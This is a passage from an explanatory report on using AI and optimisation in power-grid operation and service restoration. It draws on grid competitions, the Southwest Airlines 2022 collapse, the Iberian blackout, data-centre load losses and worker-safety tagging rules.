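Verification calculates a ceiling on the worst violation that holds for every pattern of demand within a stated range, rather than only for tested samples. The program encloses each curved step of the neural network between straight lines, carries these bounds through to the output, and splits the range into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose. For the 57-bus voltage network, Giraud and colleagues found no line overload in any test case, yet the verified ceiling was 10.96. When they added the ceiling to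 the training penalty, it fell to zero. On the 793-bus grid, the same method cut the ceiling from 38.33 to 2.12, which is still too high to guarantee safety.

A high ceiling doesn't prove that a dangerous case exists, because the calculation can greatly overestimate the worst case. One ceiling for generator output on the 793-bus grid would be about 29 times the grid's entire load, assuming the usual base of 100 megawatts. A lower ceiling also didn't always mean better results in tests. The retrained voltage network for the 300-bus grid had a worst line violation of 0.36, compared with 0.13 for the original.

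More seriously, the proxies' only inputs are the demands at each bus, which the researchers varied between 60% and 100% of their normal maximum, so the input doesn't change if a line trips. The guarantee therefore covers every pattern of demand in that range, but only on the network as modelled, not on one that has lost a line. Chen and colleagues' method can handle this better, because it starts with a simplified solution that an operator can update for the lines in service. But repair and verification both rely on the same x and g as the optimiser, so neither can correct an outdated line status or add a limit that nobody specified.

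### The power-network competitions

RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, and its research partners organised the first Learning to Run a Power Network competition in 2019, using a simulated grid with 14 substations. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the larger 2020 edition, which attracted more than 300 participants.

Each program, or agent, had to run a grid for a simulated week in five-minute steps. It could switch connections at substations, which was cheap, or change the output of power stations, which was expensive. A line disconnected automatically if it was overloaded for too long, and the run ended if any customer lost power. An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing no better than a program that did nothing, and 80 for completing the week. It could earn up to 20 more by reducing operating costs.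 Its final score was the average over 24 such weeks.

A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, scoring 59.26 on the one with attacks on lines and 51.06 on the one with varying shares of renewable energy. Every team failed to complete the same nine of the 24 weeks on the attack track and the same seven on the renewables track, and none earned any of the 20 points for cutting costs. Almost all of the unfinished weeks on the attack track were in winter, when demand was high. On the renewables track, they had the highest shares of renewable energy, including one share slightly beyond the range in the training data. Three of those seven weeks appeared impossible to complete from the start.

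Training conditions strongly affected performance. An agent from an earlier contest without attacks scored 58.21 under its original rules and 19.10 when an opponent attacked lines. Baidu's agent, which had trained against an opponent, survived a severe attack in one December scenario by taking 20 actions in four hours, some in combinations that human controllers would struggle to work out. It then failed after another attack that, according to Marot and colleagues, "a human could most probably have solved". They concluded that AI was better suited to assisting controllers than to replacing them.

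The 2021 edition also gave agents points for raising an alarm at the right time. According to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), the two best agents each completed 16 of 24 scenarios, and seven of their eight failures were in the same scenarios. An operator who used one as a backup for the other would have completed at most one more scenario.

Later work has produced much better results, but mostly by adding search and simulation to learning. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) returned to the 14-substation grid. A basic learned policy survived 1.1% of a four-week run, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. An agent that searched through possible sequences of actions survived 98.43% on average at its peak. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning alone was not enough. Results from *RL2Grid* (2025), a separate benchmark, are consistent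 with this. Agents trained without safety constraints overloaded lines, while those trained with them performed poorly and still missed the safety thresholds.

The controller built by Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 189 of 208 scenarios in the final test of the 2026 competition without any learned decision rule. The team had tried learned components in earlier versions. One that proposed actions brought no detectable improvement, one that ranked actions only matched the hand-written formula, and one that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. These results don't rule out that other learned models could help.

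Strong results in these competitions provide little evidence about the wrong-state fault, because the simulator gives every agent a complete and correct picture of the grid. Krame Kadurha and colleagues introduced a mild version of the fault by accident. On the competition's platform, their code used the grid's initial layout to calculate how power would shift between lines, even after the layout had changed. The controller still did well, probably because it tested each proposed action in a simulation that started from the current state. A real control room can run the same kind of check, but only from its estimate of the grid's state.

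### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Several of these faults occurred together in a working transport network when Southwest Airlines' schedule collapsed. A winter storm disrupted the airline's operations in Denver and Chicago, and the trade outlet ch-aviation reports that it cancelled 16,900 flights over 11 days and stranded more than two million passengers. Southwest was using conventional optimisation software, so the case is evidence about AI only by analogy.

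The most detailed account is the *Written Testimony of Captain Casey Murray* (2023), which Murray, the president of the pilots' union, gave to a US Senate committee. The union was an interested party and had complained about the airline's scheduling technology for years. Murray describes two programs. "Baker" rearranged aircraft and passengers after a disruption but took little account of crews, an essential constraint. "SkySolver" then assigned the crews separately, and its solutions could contradict Baker's.

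SkySolver also had outdated information. In Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?*, Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, explained that the program was good at changing future schedules, but a wave of late cancellations had overwhelmed it. The system had not recorded earlier changes to crews' schedules, so it couldn't assign crews properly to new flights. Any solution it produced could be for a flight whose departure time had passed.

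Staff tried to take over with pencil and paper. They couldn't repair the schedule quickly enough, for three connected reasons:

- They didn't know where the crews were. The crew lists were wrong, so schedulers had to find people by telephone, and crews waited on hold for hours.
- Each flight needed pilots and flight attendants at the same airport, with enough legal working time left. Crews used up that time while they waited.
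- New cancellations kept undoing finished work. On 22 December schedulers had already planned around the previous night's delays when late cancellations forced them to start again.

In a hypothetical case, 50 schedulers each need 15 minutes to find a crew and give it a legal assignment, so together they can handle 200 crews an hour. If cancellations displace 250 crews an hour, the backlog grows by 50 crews every hour, however skilled the schedulers are.

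On 26 December Southwest decided to cut its flights by more than half until 29 December to make the problem smaller. According to Murray, even this displaced more crews, because the airline cancelled flights without checking which ones had crews available. He says nearly all the cancelled flights had a captain and a first officer when Southwest cancelled them. He also counted 517 empty flights to reposition aircraft and crews, and estimated that more than 1,000 pilots were on duty for over 15 hours, which made fatigue a safety concern.

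Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, denied that this was a "technology event" and said the weather had disrupted the network and pushed the software beyond what it could handle. His view has some support, since Murray himself says that other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble. The solver was probably less at fault than the way Southwest combined its programs and kept their data up to date. But a scheduling system has to work during storms, and Southwest had no manual process that could replace it at that scale.

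The US Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest for breaches of consumer-protection law, and the airline settled without accepting the findings. The department's *Consent Order* (2025) later amended the penalty. The department waived the final $11 million payment, crediting the airline for better punctuality and for investing in its network operations (Fortune, 2025).

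## How can well-optimised parts make the whole network worse?

Southwest owned both of the programs that contradicted each other, so it could have connected them. Most infrastructure networks have many owners, each using its own software to reduce its own costs. A local optimisation failure occurs when each part is optimised well for its own objective but the network performs worse. It can happen without a fault in any optimiser, so testing each one separately won't reveal it.

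### Two roads

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, describe the price of anarchy as the gap between the outcome when people decide separately in their own interest and the most efficient outcome possible for everyone. Economists usually express it as a ratio, dividing the cost of the worst stable outcome by the lowest cost the group could achieve together.

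The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads lead to a city. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60x minutes, where x is the share of drivers using it, so it takes 60 minutes only if everyone is on it. The short road is never slower, so every driver chooses it, and each trip takes 60 minutes.

If a planner could assign drivers to roads, the average journey in minutes would be

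x · 60x + (1 − x) · 60 = 60(1 − x + x²)

This is lowest at x = ½, where it equals 45. Half the drivers take 30 minutes and the other half take 60, so nobody is worse off than before. But the arrangement doesn't last without enforcement, because anyone on the long road can save almost 30 minutes by switching. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

Each driver on the short road slows down the others on it but considers only their own journey. Better information can therefore make the average journey longer. If drivers split evenly between the roads out of habit, the average would be 45 minutes. An app that correctly told each driver which road was faster would raise it to 60.

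### Devices that start together

Electricity networks depend on customers not all doing the same thing at once. In an invented example, 100,000 heat pumps each draw 3 kilowatts and run 30% of the time. If they switch on and off independently, their total draw averages 90 megawatts and rarely varies from that by more than about one megawatt. If one price signal starts them all together, they draw 300 megawatts. Each owner may save money, but the local network has to carry more than three times the usual load from the heat pumps.

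A simple timer could cause this without AI. AI could make it harder to foresee, because forecasting models trained on the same prices may select the same cheap half-hour even with no common command.

Simulations show that automated control can also smooth demand. The research organisation RAND describes a model of one very cold week in Europe, when heating strained the grid. AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. AI that moved consumption to cheaper times of day had little effect on prices, but it improved reserves and prevented sharp fluctuations in demand. Shifting demand can therefore help the grid, but it becomes dangerous when many devices shift to the same moment, which is more likely if their owners or suppliers don't coordinate.

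Most evidence from real grids concerns power generation. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) notes that changes in market schedules at the top of the hour have contributed to oscillations, in which power swings back and forth across the network. The energy trade outlet Enlit reports that the investigation of the 2025 Iberian blackout found a similar problem. When prices turn negative, solar plants may cut their output rapidly, abruptly changing flows on the transmission grid. Both cases involve conventional markets and controls, not AI.

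### RAND's simulated grid

A RAND working paper by Tapia and colleagues simulates what would happen to a grid as more of the companies on it adopted AI. In the model, an "AI-enabled" company has some advantage over the others, such as being able to consider more options, but no company runs an actual AI system.

The model has two kinds of company. Generators choose how much electricity to produce, which costs them money. Load aggregators, which manage demand on behalf of many customers, choose how much consumption to take on, which earns them money. All of them also pay a penalty when total supply and demand don't match. In simplified form, the payoff of company i is

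uᵢ = (its own revenue or minus its own cost) − λ × |supply − demand|

where λ is large enough to make the mismatch matter. The researchers measured social welfare by adding up all the revenues, then subtracting all the costs and a single mismatch penalty. When one company changes its plan, its own payoff and social welfare change by the same amount. So this isn't the problem on Pigou's roads, because no company can gain by making the group worse off.

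The companies can still get stuck. Suppose a generator and an aggregator are both at 50 megawatts, and both would do better at 80. If either moves alone, the 30-megawatt mismatch costs it more than it gains. They would benefit only by moving together, but the model allows only one company to move at a time.

Each simulation had 1,000 steps. At every step, the program cut some companies off from communications at random and then picked one company to update its plan. If that company was cut off, it kept its old plan. Otherwise it chose action a with probability

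Pr(a) = exp(T·u(a)) / Σ exp(T·u(a′))

where the sum covers all the actions it could consider. Better actions are more likely, but a company occasionally picks a bad one. A higher T makes this rarer.

In the main experiment, AI-enabled companies could choose from every possible action, while the others could choose only from actions close to their current one. The researchers reasoned that people can't evaluate every option and may prefer to avoid large changes. They ran 50 simulations for each of seven settings. Five settings had one, three, six, ten or twelve AI-enabled companies of each type, and the other two had AI in six generators only or six aggregators only.

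With few AI-enabled companies, social welfare rose steadily, though sometimes slowly, towards its maximum near zero on the model's scale. With one AI-enabled company of each type, the average final value was about −15,000. With many AI-enabled companies, the simulations approached the maximum faster, but more of them then fell towards a worse equilibrium at about −4.5 million. They were unlikely to recover, and in the baseline version, where every company could choose from all actions, none that settled there ever left.

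They also tested three other advantages separately: more frequent plan updates, half the risk of losing communications, and a higher T. None caused the same drift.

Narrower choices help because they keep mistakes small. If a company can change its output by at most 5 megawatts, the next company can probably offset any mismatch this creates. But if a company can drop from 100 megawatts to zero in one step, closing the gap may take many small moves. The next company to move may also be of the wrong type, be unable to change its plan enough, or make its own mistake.

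The risk to the network also depends on how many companies can make large mistakes. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI-enabled company makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 turns. If a tenth of the companies are AI-enabled, about 10% of simulations will contain at least one such mistake. If eight-tenths are, about 55% will. A grid could therefore perform well during early adoption and badly later, even if no company's software gets worse.

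When every company, including the AI-enabled ones, could choose only nearby actions, the simulations settled at about −970,000. This was much better than the bad equilibrium but much worse than the result with a few unrestricted companies. In this model, a few companies that search widely help the group find a good plan, and a cautious majority helps the group stick to it.

There are good reasons not to rely on these results. The paper has not had formal peer review, and it tests one algorithm on one model. More seriously, the researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier study that supplied the model. They found a similar stable equilibrium, but also a second, better outcome near zero that the earlier study had not reported. They acknowledge that their main finding, that widespread AI makes the grid lose this better outcome, could be a product of their own implementation. The paper is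 also inconsistent about the best number of AI-enabled companies. The text reports fast and fairly stable results with six of each type, but the graph it cites shows three.

RAND's public summary describes these as simulations of "a working power grid". That is too strong, because the model can't represent an overloaded line or a failed substation and so can't show a blackout. The paper's recommendation of human oversight also goes somewhat beyond its evidence. The simulated companies without AI stabilised the grid because they took small steps, and software can be limited to small steps too.

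### Virginia's data centres

Conventional equipment has already produced a similar effect on a real grid. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects against voltage surges, failed on a transmission line in Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it three times at each end. Reconnecting often restores a line after a brief fault, but here it produced six short circuits in 82 seconds, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid.

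The official account is *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards. NERC found that all the lost demand came from data centres, whose own protection systems had switched them to backup power. No utility equipment had disconnected any of that demand.

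Some of that protection counts voltage dips. A typical setting transfers a data centre to backup power after three dips in one minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The first three dips in Virginia came within 16 seconds. About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

The mechanism fits the pattern well, because the utility's equipment correctly tried to restore the line and the data centres' equipment correctly protected the computers from an unreliable supply, but nobody had designed the two to work together. However, the equipment followed fixed settings rather than optimising anything, and the network came to little harm. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and voltage peaked at 7% above its nominal level before controllers reduced it by switching off equipment that supports voltage. NERC says the voltage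 never reached a level that threatened reliability. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*, which puts the number of data centres at 60, has a more dramatic headline than these findings justify.

A larger event followed two years later in the same region. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that about 3,800 megawatts of load left the grid after another line fault, the largest such loss that the regional grid operator, PJM, had experienced. According to PJM, a first group of data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power, which raised the voltage, and a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts then left. (The figures are preliminary and add up to slightly more than the total.) PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes. The 2026 event fits the pattern better than the 2024 one because some data centres protected themselves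 in a way that created the disturbance that drove others off.

Engineers disagree about what was at fault. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were too sensitive and were disconnecting too early. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues that the sites disconnected together because the industry had copied the same designs from site to site, and that no individual setting was wrong. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a sensitive setting has almost no downside for a single building but becomes a bad one when thousands of devices in one region share it.

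### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power entirely. ENTSO-E, the association of the transmission system operators that run Europe's high-voltage grids, summarised the final investigation in its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The investigation found no single root cause. The causes it lists involve conventional controls, protection settings and procedures, and none is an AI system.

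The problem was high voltage. Equipment on an alternating-current grid exchanges reactive power, which does no useful work, and a generator lowers the voltage when it absorbs this power. Renewable plants in Spain absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so a plant that halved its output also halved the reactive power it absorbed and did less to keep the voltage down.

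Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the sequence. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and voltages rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because its voltage was too high, which removed 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, followed by 928 megawatts within the next two seconds. Each loss also reduced the absorption of reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Emergency systems then cut off customers automatically, as intended, but these systems were designed mainly for a shortage of generation and couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

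Several of these events fit the pattern. Plants that kept to the fixed proportion were following Spanish rules, and those that disconnected at high voltage protected their own equipment but made conditions worse for their neighbours. In the half-hour before the blackout, controllers calmed two episodes of oscillation by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to push voltage up.

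Other causes don't fit, because some parts of the system were not doing their own jobs well:

- Several large conventional generators did not reliably absorb as much reactive power as they were supposed to.
- Some plants had set their protection to disconnect at voltages below the required limit.
- Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, although some plants only had to stay connected up to that level.
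- Staff had to switch on shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to add the rest.

Local optimisation therefore better explains how the failure spread than why the grid was so vulnerable. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the investigation's conclusion that the key phenomenon was ineffective voltage control in Spain. Better coordination between plants would have helped, but so would enforcing the existing rules.

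### Four remedies

**Shared limits** restrict what each part may do. On Pigou's roads, capping the short road at half the traffic cuts the average journey to 45 minutes. A toll that drivers value at 30 minutes has the same effect, because it makes each driver pay for the delay they cause others. The equivalent for data centres is a ride-through requirement, which obliges them to stay connected during voltage dips of a given depth and length. Texas began applying one in August 2026. Savalia writes in Power Magazine that some existing sites lack the equipment to comply.

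Limits also need enforcement. Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, notes that Spain's rules for conventional generators provided for financial penalties, but the body responsible had never designed them. A common limit can also synchronise failures, because if every data centre's protection only just meets it, a slightly deeper dip will disconnect them all at once. Requiring different delays at different sites would reduce this risk.

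**Randomised timing** is cheaper and suits demand that can wait. Suppose each of the 100,000 heat pumps needs to run for 18 minutes in the next hour. If they all start at once, they draw 300 megawatts for 18 minutes and then nothing. If each starts at a random time in the first 42 minutes, they all still finish within the hour, but the peak is about 129 megawatts. Demand also takes 18 minutes to reach that peak, which gives power stations time to respond. Random delays could also help when data centres return to the grid, since NERC warns that reconnecting large loads in an uncontrolled way can cause its own problems. They do little on Pigou's roads, because the problem there is how many drivers choose the short road, not when they set off.

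**A coordinator with authority over the parts** can change several of them at once, which separate companies can't do. Tapia and colleagues suggest that such a coordinator might be able to move their simulated grid out of the worse equilibrium. Spain and Portugal offer a rough comparison. According to Morão, Spain's transmission operator emailed renewable plants their reactive power instructions and gave them several days to comply, while Portugal's sent targets in real time directly to plants larger than one megawatt. No generators disconnected in Portugal during the 78 seconds in which Spain's were failing.

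Morão takes this as proof that real-time control prevents such failures. The comparison gives some support for that view but can't isolate the effect of real-time control, because Portugal's voltage limit was also lower than Spain's (420 kilovolts instead of 435) and the cascade began in Spain. Portugal still blacked out because its grid was connected to Spain's. A coordinator can only protect a network if its authority covers all the parts that can bring the network down. Adding a coordinator also creates a new risk, because if its estimate of the network's state is wrong, it can give every part a bad instruction at once.

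**System-wide tests before wide adoption** should simulate many copies of a product together with the other equipment on the network. They should also cover high levels of adoption, because Tapia and colleagues warn that early successes might hide problems that appear only when most companies use the technology. A pilot with 1,000 heat pumps adds at most 3 megawatts, so it would show nothing unusual. RAND recommends that regulators set up "sandboxes" where companies can test AI before using it on the grid.

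These tests depend on accurate models of the parts. Rooftop solar panels contributed to the Iberian collapse, but grid operators could not monitor most of them. In January 2025, NERC recommended that grid companies require models of how large loads respond to disturbances and study how much demand a fault could remove. When the 3,800-megawatt loss occurred 18 months later, NERC still had no mandatory standard for data centres. Six days before the loss, the US energy regulator had ordered NERC to submit the first standards by the end of 2026. Wharton says these will not set minimum ride-through requirements, which NERC expects to add in 2027.

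## What can go wrong when AI plans the restoration of service?

Restoring service is riskier than routine operation because some equipment is damaged, some measurements are missing, and people may be working on the lines. AI planners for this work are newer than the conventional software that reroutes power around faults, and researchers have tested them mostly in simulation.

### Switching power around a fault

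Local electricity networks consist largely of feeders, lines that carry power outwards from a substation. Neighbouring feeders meet at tie switches, which normally stay open. Automatic fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) uses these switches to reroute power:

1. A tree falls on a line, and a circuit breaker cuts off the feeder.
2. Sensors that detected the surge of current show which section contains the fault.
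3. The software opens the switches on both sides of that section.
4. The usual substation supplies customers upstream of the fault again. The software closes a tie switch so that a neighbouring feeder supplies those beyond it.
5. Crews repair the damaged section, whose customers wait until the work is done.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) covers 266 service restoration operations at five utilities, all with conventional automation. Fully automatic switching typically took less than a minute, while switching that needed a controller's approval could take five minutes or more. Fully automatic switching reduced the number of customers interrupted by about 55%, compared with 35% for switching that needed approval.

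This is weaker evidence for leaving people out than it appears, because the count includes only interruptions longer than five minutes. An outage that a controller ends in six minutes counts the same as one that lasts for hours. Measured in customer-minutes without power, the reductions were much closer, at 53% and 47%. The comparison is also partly between different utilities, and all the percentages depend on estimates of what would have happened without the software.

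AI has begun to help with the second step. Idaho National Laboratory's *SI-Assisted Fault Detection*, a February 2026 technology profile that uses "SI" for AI, rates these tools 7 out of 9 for technical readiness. They recognise types of fault from voltage patterns, which can help a crew decide what equipment to bring but may not help much in finding the fault. The laboratory expects the tools to be mainly passive aids for the first few years, with existing protection working independently of them.

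### Overloads and outdated switch positions

Closing a tie switch can overload the neighbouring feeder. The program described in Oracle's *Fault Location, Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)* therefore calculates the load before the fault, the spare capacity on each alternative feeder, and the effect of every possible switching plan.

After a long outage, the load before the fault is a poor guide to the load when power returns. Nearly all heaters, fridges and air conditioners need to run by then, so they start together and keep running until they reach their set temperatures. Engineers call this surge cold load pickup. Motors add a shorter surge because they draw several times their running current as they start.

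In an invented example, a feeder can carry 10 megawatts and is carrying 7. A section that has lost power normally draws 2 megawatts, so the expected total after reconnecting it is 9. Of those 2 megawatts, 0.9 goes to 1,000 heat pumps that each use 3 kilowatts and run 30% of the time. But after a cold night without power, all the heat pumps start at once and draw 3 megawatts, which raises the total to 11.1. The feeder may then trip, cutting off customers who had power throughout the night. If the controller reconnects the section in three equal groups, waiting for each group's demand to return to normal before adding the next, the total peaks at 9.7 megawatts.

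Rooftop solar panels can also hide some of the load. A section that drew 2 megawatts from the grid before the fault may have been using 3, with its panels supplying the rest. Panels usually wait several minutes after power returns before they reconnect, and until then the feeder has to supply all 3 megawatts.

Outdated switch positions are harder to allow for. Suppose a crew closes a switch by hand during a storm and the crew's radio message never reaches the control room. The software's model still shows the switch as open, so a plan that looks safe could send power into a damaged line. The process in Oracle (2021) includes requesting fresh readings from field devices. This would correct an old reading from a working device, but not the recorded position of a switch that has no sensor or has lost its radio link.

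The Department of Energy concluded that communications for automatic restoration need to be more resilient than the power network, because they have to work when the network is damaged. Juvekar, Atienza and colleagues warn in *Power System Contingencies to Evaluate FLISR Systems* that losing a single device could affect the process. One solution is to let field devices make switching decisions among themselves. NEMA, a US manufacturers' association, points out in *Integrating a Fault Location Isolation and Restoration System* that such a scheme can keep working without its link to the control centre. But the controller may then be unable to see what the devices have done or to stop them.

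### Worker-protection tags

The most dangerous switching mistake is to energise a line while people are working on it. OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety regulator, describes how crews and controllers prevent this. The crew member in charge asks the controller to de-energise the line. Staff open every switch that could feed power to it, disable those switches where possible, and attach tags forbidding anyone to operate them. The controller also disables and tags automatic and remote-controlled switches. The crew may treat the line as dead only after testing it for voltage and then connecting it to earth.

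A "clearance" is permission to work on a line. Under the federal rule for construction work, which FindLaw reproduces, only the employee in charge may release it, unless the employer has formally transferred that responsibility. Before releasing it, this person must tell every worker that the release is coming, make sure they are all clear of the line, have the earth connections removed, and report to the controller. Nobody may remove the tags before the release. If several crews are working on the line, all of them must release their clearances before anyone re-energises it.

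No optimiser may clear a tag, because only the people at the site can confirm that everyone is away from the line. If software guessed this from phone locations and the usual length of a job, and was right 99% of the time, it would expose ten crews to a live line for every 1,000 tags it cleared.

A tag also has to be a fixed limit in the software, not a penalty that other benefits can outweigh. Suppose an engineer sets the penalty for ignoring a tag at 10,000 customer-hours. A plan that ignores the tag but restores 5,000 customers three hours sooner saves 15,000 customer-hours, so the optimiser would choose it and energise the tagged line.

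Commercial software can avoid operating tagged devices, but the utility has to set it up to do so. Oracle's *Possible Blocking Scenarios* explains that a utility could make the program skip any plan that would operate a tagged device, or block any device with a crew on site. The second protection works only if crew locations are recorded correctly. A software block also doesn't replace disabling the switch itself. OSHA notes that stray radio waves have operated remote-controlled switches, and its definition of energy-isolating devices excludes push buttons and selector switches.

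Crews also work on live lines, using a "hot-line tag" to stop equipment from automatically restoring power after a fault. *Tagging Procedures*, from Snohomish PUD, a utility in Washington State, allows a controller to set this protection remotely. On the switch described in S&C's *Manual Hot Line Tag*, the protection ends only when every manual and electronic tag has been cleared, but a remote command can normally clear a tag set remotely. Restoration software with the same permissions as a controller could therefore clear that tag. The operator should not give the software permission to do so.

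### Rebuilding a dead grid

After a total blackout, there may be no live feeder nearby to supply power. Most large power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls, so controllers begin with a black start, using plants that can start without outside power, such as some hydroelectric stations and gas turbines. The first plant energises a line to a larger plant, and controllers add customers in blocks as output grows. They usually build several separate islands of supply, match their voltage, frequency and timing, and join them together. Restoration is slow, and took about 16 hours for Spain's transmission grid after the 2025 blackout.

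Cold load pickup is particularly dangerous in a small island. If controllers connect a district they expect to draw 10 megawatts and it draws 20, the frequency may fall far enough to trip the plant, and they would then have to start again.

The order also has to account for services outside the grid that the grid depends on. Suppose a plan needs a remote-controlled switch in six hours, but the switch communicates through a mobile phone mast whose battery will last four. A program that restores the largest number of customers first could leave the mast until later and lose control of the switch, so a crew would have to drive to the switch. A power station may also need water from a pumping station that has no electricity.

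An optimiser can account for these dependencies if someone enters them as constraints, but the information often belongs to another company. Before the North Hyde fire, for instance, none of the electricity companies knew that losing one supply point would stop critical systems at Heathrow.

### Which job comes first?

Even with perfect information, software can't determine the right order for repairs until someone decides what counts. In another invented example, one crew has three jobs:

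- Job A takes two hours and restores 1,000 customers.
- Job B takes one hour and restores 400.
- Job C takes three hours and restores a pumping station, whose tank will be empty in 4.5 hours.

A common rule is to rank jobs by customers restored per hour of work. Job A scores 500 and job B scores 400. Job C comes last because the pumping station counts as a single customer. The table shows this order and three others, ignoring travel time.

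| Order | Customer-hours lost at A and B | Pumping station restored | Time the tank is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3,200 | After 6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| A, C, B | 4,400 | After 5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| B, C, A | 6,400 | After 4 hours | None |
| C, A, B | 7,400 | After 3 hours | None |

In the first row, 1,000 customers wait two hours and 400 wait three, which makes 3,200 customer-hours. Choosing B, C, A doubles that figure but keeps the water on. Whether this is worth it depends on who relies on the water, such as a hospital or the fire service, and how well the customers at A can manage without electricity.

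Counting the pumping station as more than one customer does not produce the order B, C, A, whatever number is used. A program that minimises total customer-hours lost chooses A, B, C if the station counts as fewer than 1,200 customers, A, C, B if it counts as 1,200 to 1,500, and C, A, B if it counts as more. The last order saves the tank but wastes 1,000 customer-hours. To get B, C, A, someone has to give the program a deadline of 4.5 hours for finishing C.

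How much time to leave before the deadline is a judgement about risk. The order B, C, A leaves only 30 minutes to spare, so the tank could run dry if the repair at B is slow. A cautious controller might choose C, A, B, which leaves 90 minutes. People can also change the constraints. If the water company persuades its customers to use 10% less, the tank will last five hours, and A, C, B will work with no time to spare. A second crew, perhaps borrowed from a neighbouring utility, could do C while the first does A and B.

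### Learned planners in simulated storms

Amani, Ardali and Kargarian (2026), in *Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration*, trained a policy to assign repair crews as new damage reports arrive. They tested it against an optimiser and simple ranking rules in 300 simulated hurricanes and floods on two standard test networks. The policy left a median of 28 megawatt-hours of demand unserved, compared with 30 for the optimiser and 44 for a rule that ranks jobs by their value relative to the time they take. The policy's gain over that rule is substantial, but its gain over the optimiser is small compared with the variation between storms. The middle half of results ran from 22 to 37 for the policy and from 24 to 36 for the optimiser.

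The policy's main advantage over the optimiser is speed. It updated a plan in 8 milliseconds, while the optimiser took 30 seconds. The researchers argue that the optimiser is therefore impractical when plans change often. But crews spend far longer than 30 seconds travelling and making repairs, which means many controllers could wait for the optimiser.

The storms in this test came from formulas for damage. For wind, the chance that a component fails is

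Pr(damage) = Φ( ln(V/V₅₀) / β )

where V is the wind speed, V₅₀ is the speed at which half of such components fail, β measures how much they vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is sensitive to V₅₀. With β at 0.2 and a wind of 40 metres per second, poles with a V₅₀ of 50 have a 13% chance of damage. If age has reduced V₅₀ to 45, the chance is 28%. A utility that used the wrong value could send too few crews to the area. Amani and colleagues used the same kind of formula to generate storms for both training and testing, so their results don't show how well it predicts real damage.

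*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) uses the language model GPT-5.4 to plan restoration on simulated networks with 33, 69 and 118 buses. Conventional software lists the possible actions, such as repairing a line or closing a tie switch. The language model proposes several plans, a power-flow program checks each one for voltage problems and overloads, and the language model picks one. The software carries out only the first action in that plan, then repeats the process.

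In 25 test scenarios per network, the system restored more load, weighted by priority, than a conventional search program. The gain was 3–7% in five of the six settings and 31% in the sixth, which used the largest network and allowed only ten actions. The results don't include a measure of variation between scenarios, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The language model formatted every response correctly on the largest network, but this is little evidence of the quality of the plans.

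The simulation also leaves out the hazards that matter most in the field. For each possible action, it checks whether a line has failed or a tie switch is open, but not whether a tag is in place or a crew is on the line. Repairing a line takes one step, the same as closing a switch. If an action breaks a limit, the simulator cancels it and restores the network's previous state, but on a real network, reopening a switch would not undo an injury.

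Learned planners can also vary from one trial to the next. *Dual-Head Physics-Informed Graph Decision Transformer for Distribution System Restoration* (2025) compares its own method with two standard ones on a small simulated feeder. Over 50 trials, one of the standard methods consistently settled on inferior plans, which restored between 1,000 and about 3,007 kilowatts. An operator would therefore need to test each trained version of a planner, not just the training method. *Outage Detection in Self-Healing Smart Grids Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses hand-designed test outages on three modified networks. These tests are useful for checking known difficulties but don't reproduce the confusion of a storm.

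### Estimating when power will return

Estimates of restoration time are backed by stronger evidence, because researchers can check them against real outages. *Predicting Estimated Times of Restoration for Electrical Outages Using Longitudinal Tabular Transformers* (Bogireddy, Muthukaruppan and Carls, 2025) studied 242,928 storm outages at six companies owned by the US utility group Exelon. Its model makes a new estimate each time staff update an outage record, for example when a crew arrives or leaves for a more urgent job.

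The table compares the model's errors with those in the estimates the companies published during the same storms. The measure is root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes and to estimates that affected many customers for a long time.

| Company | Published estimates, error in hours | Model, error in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
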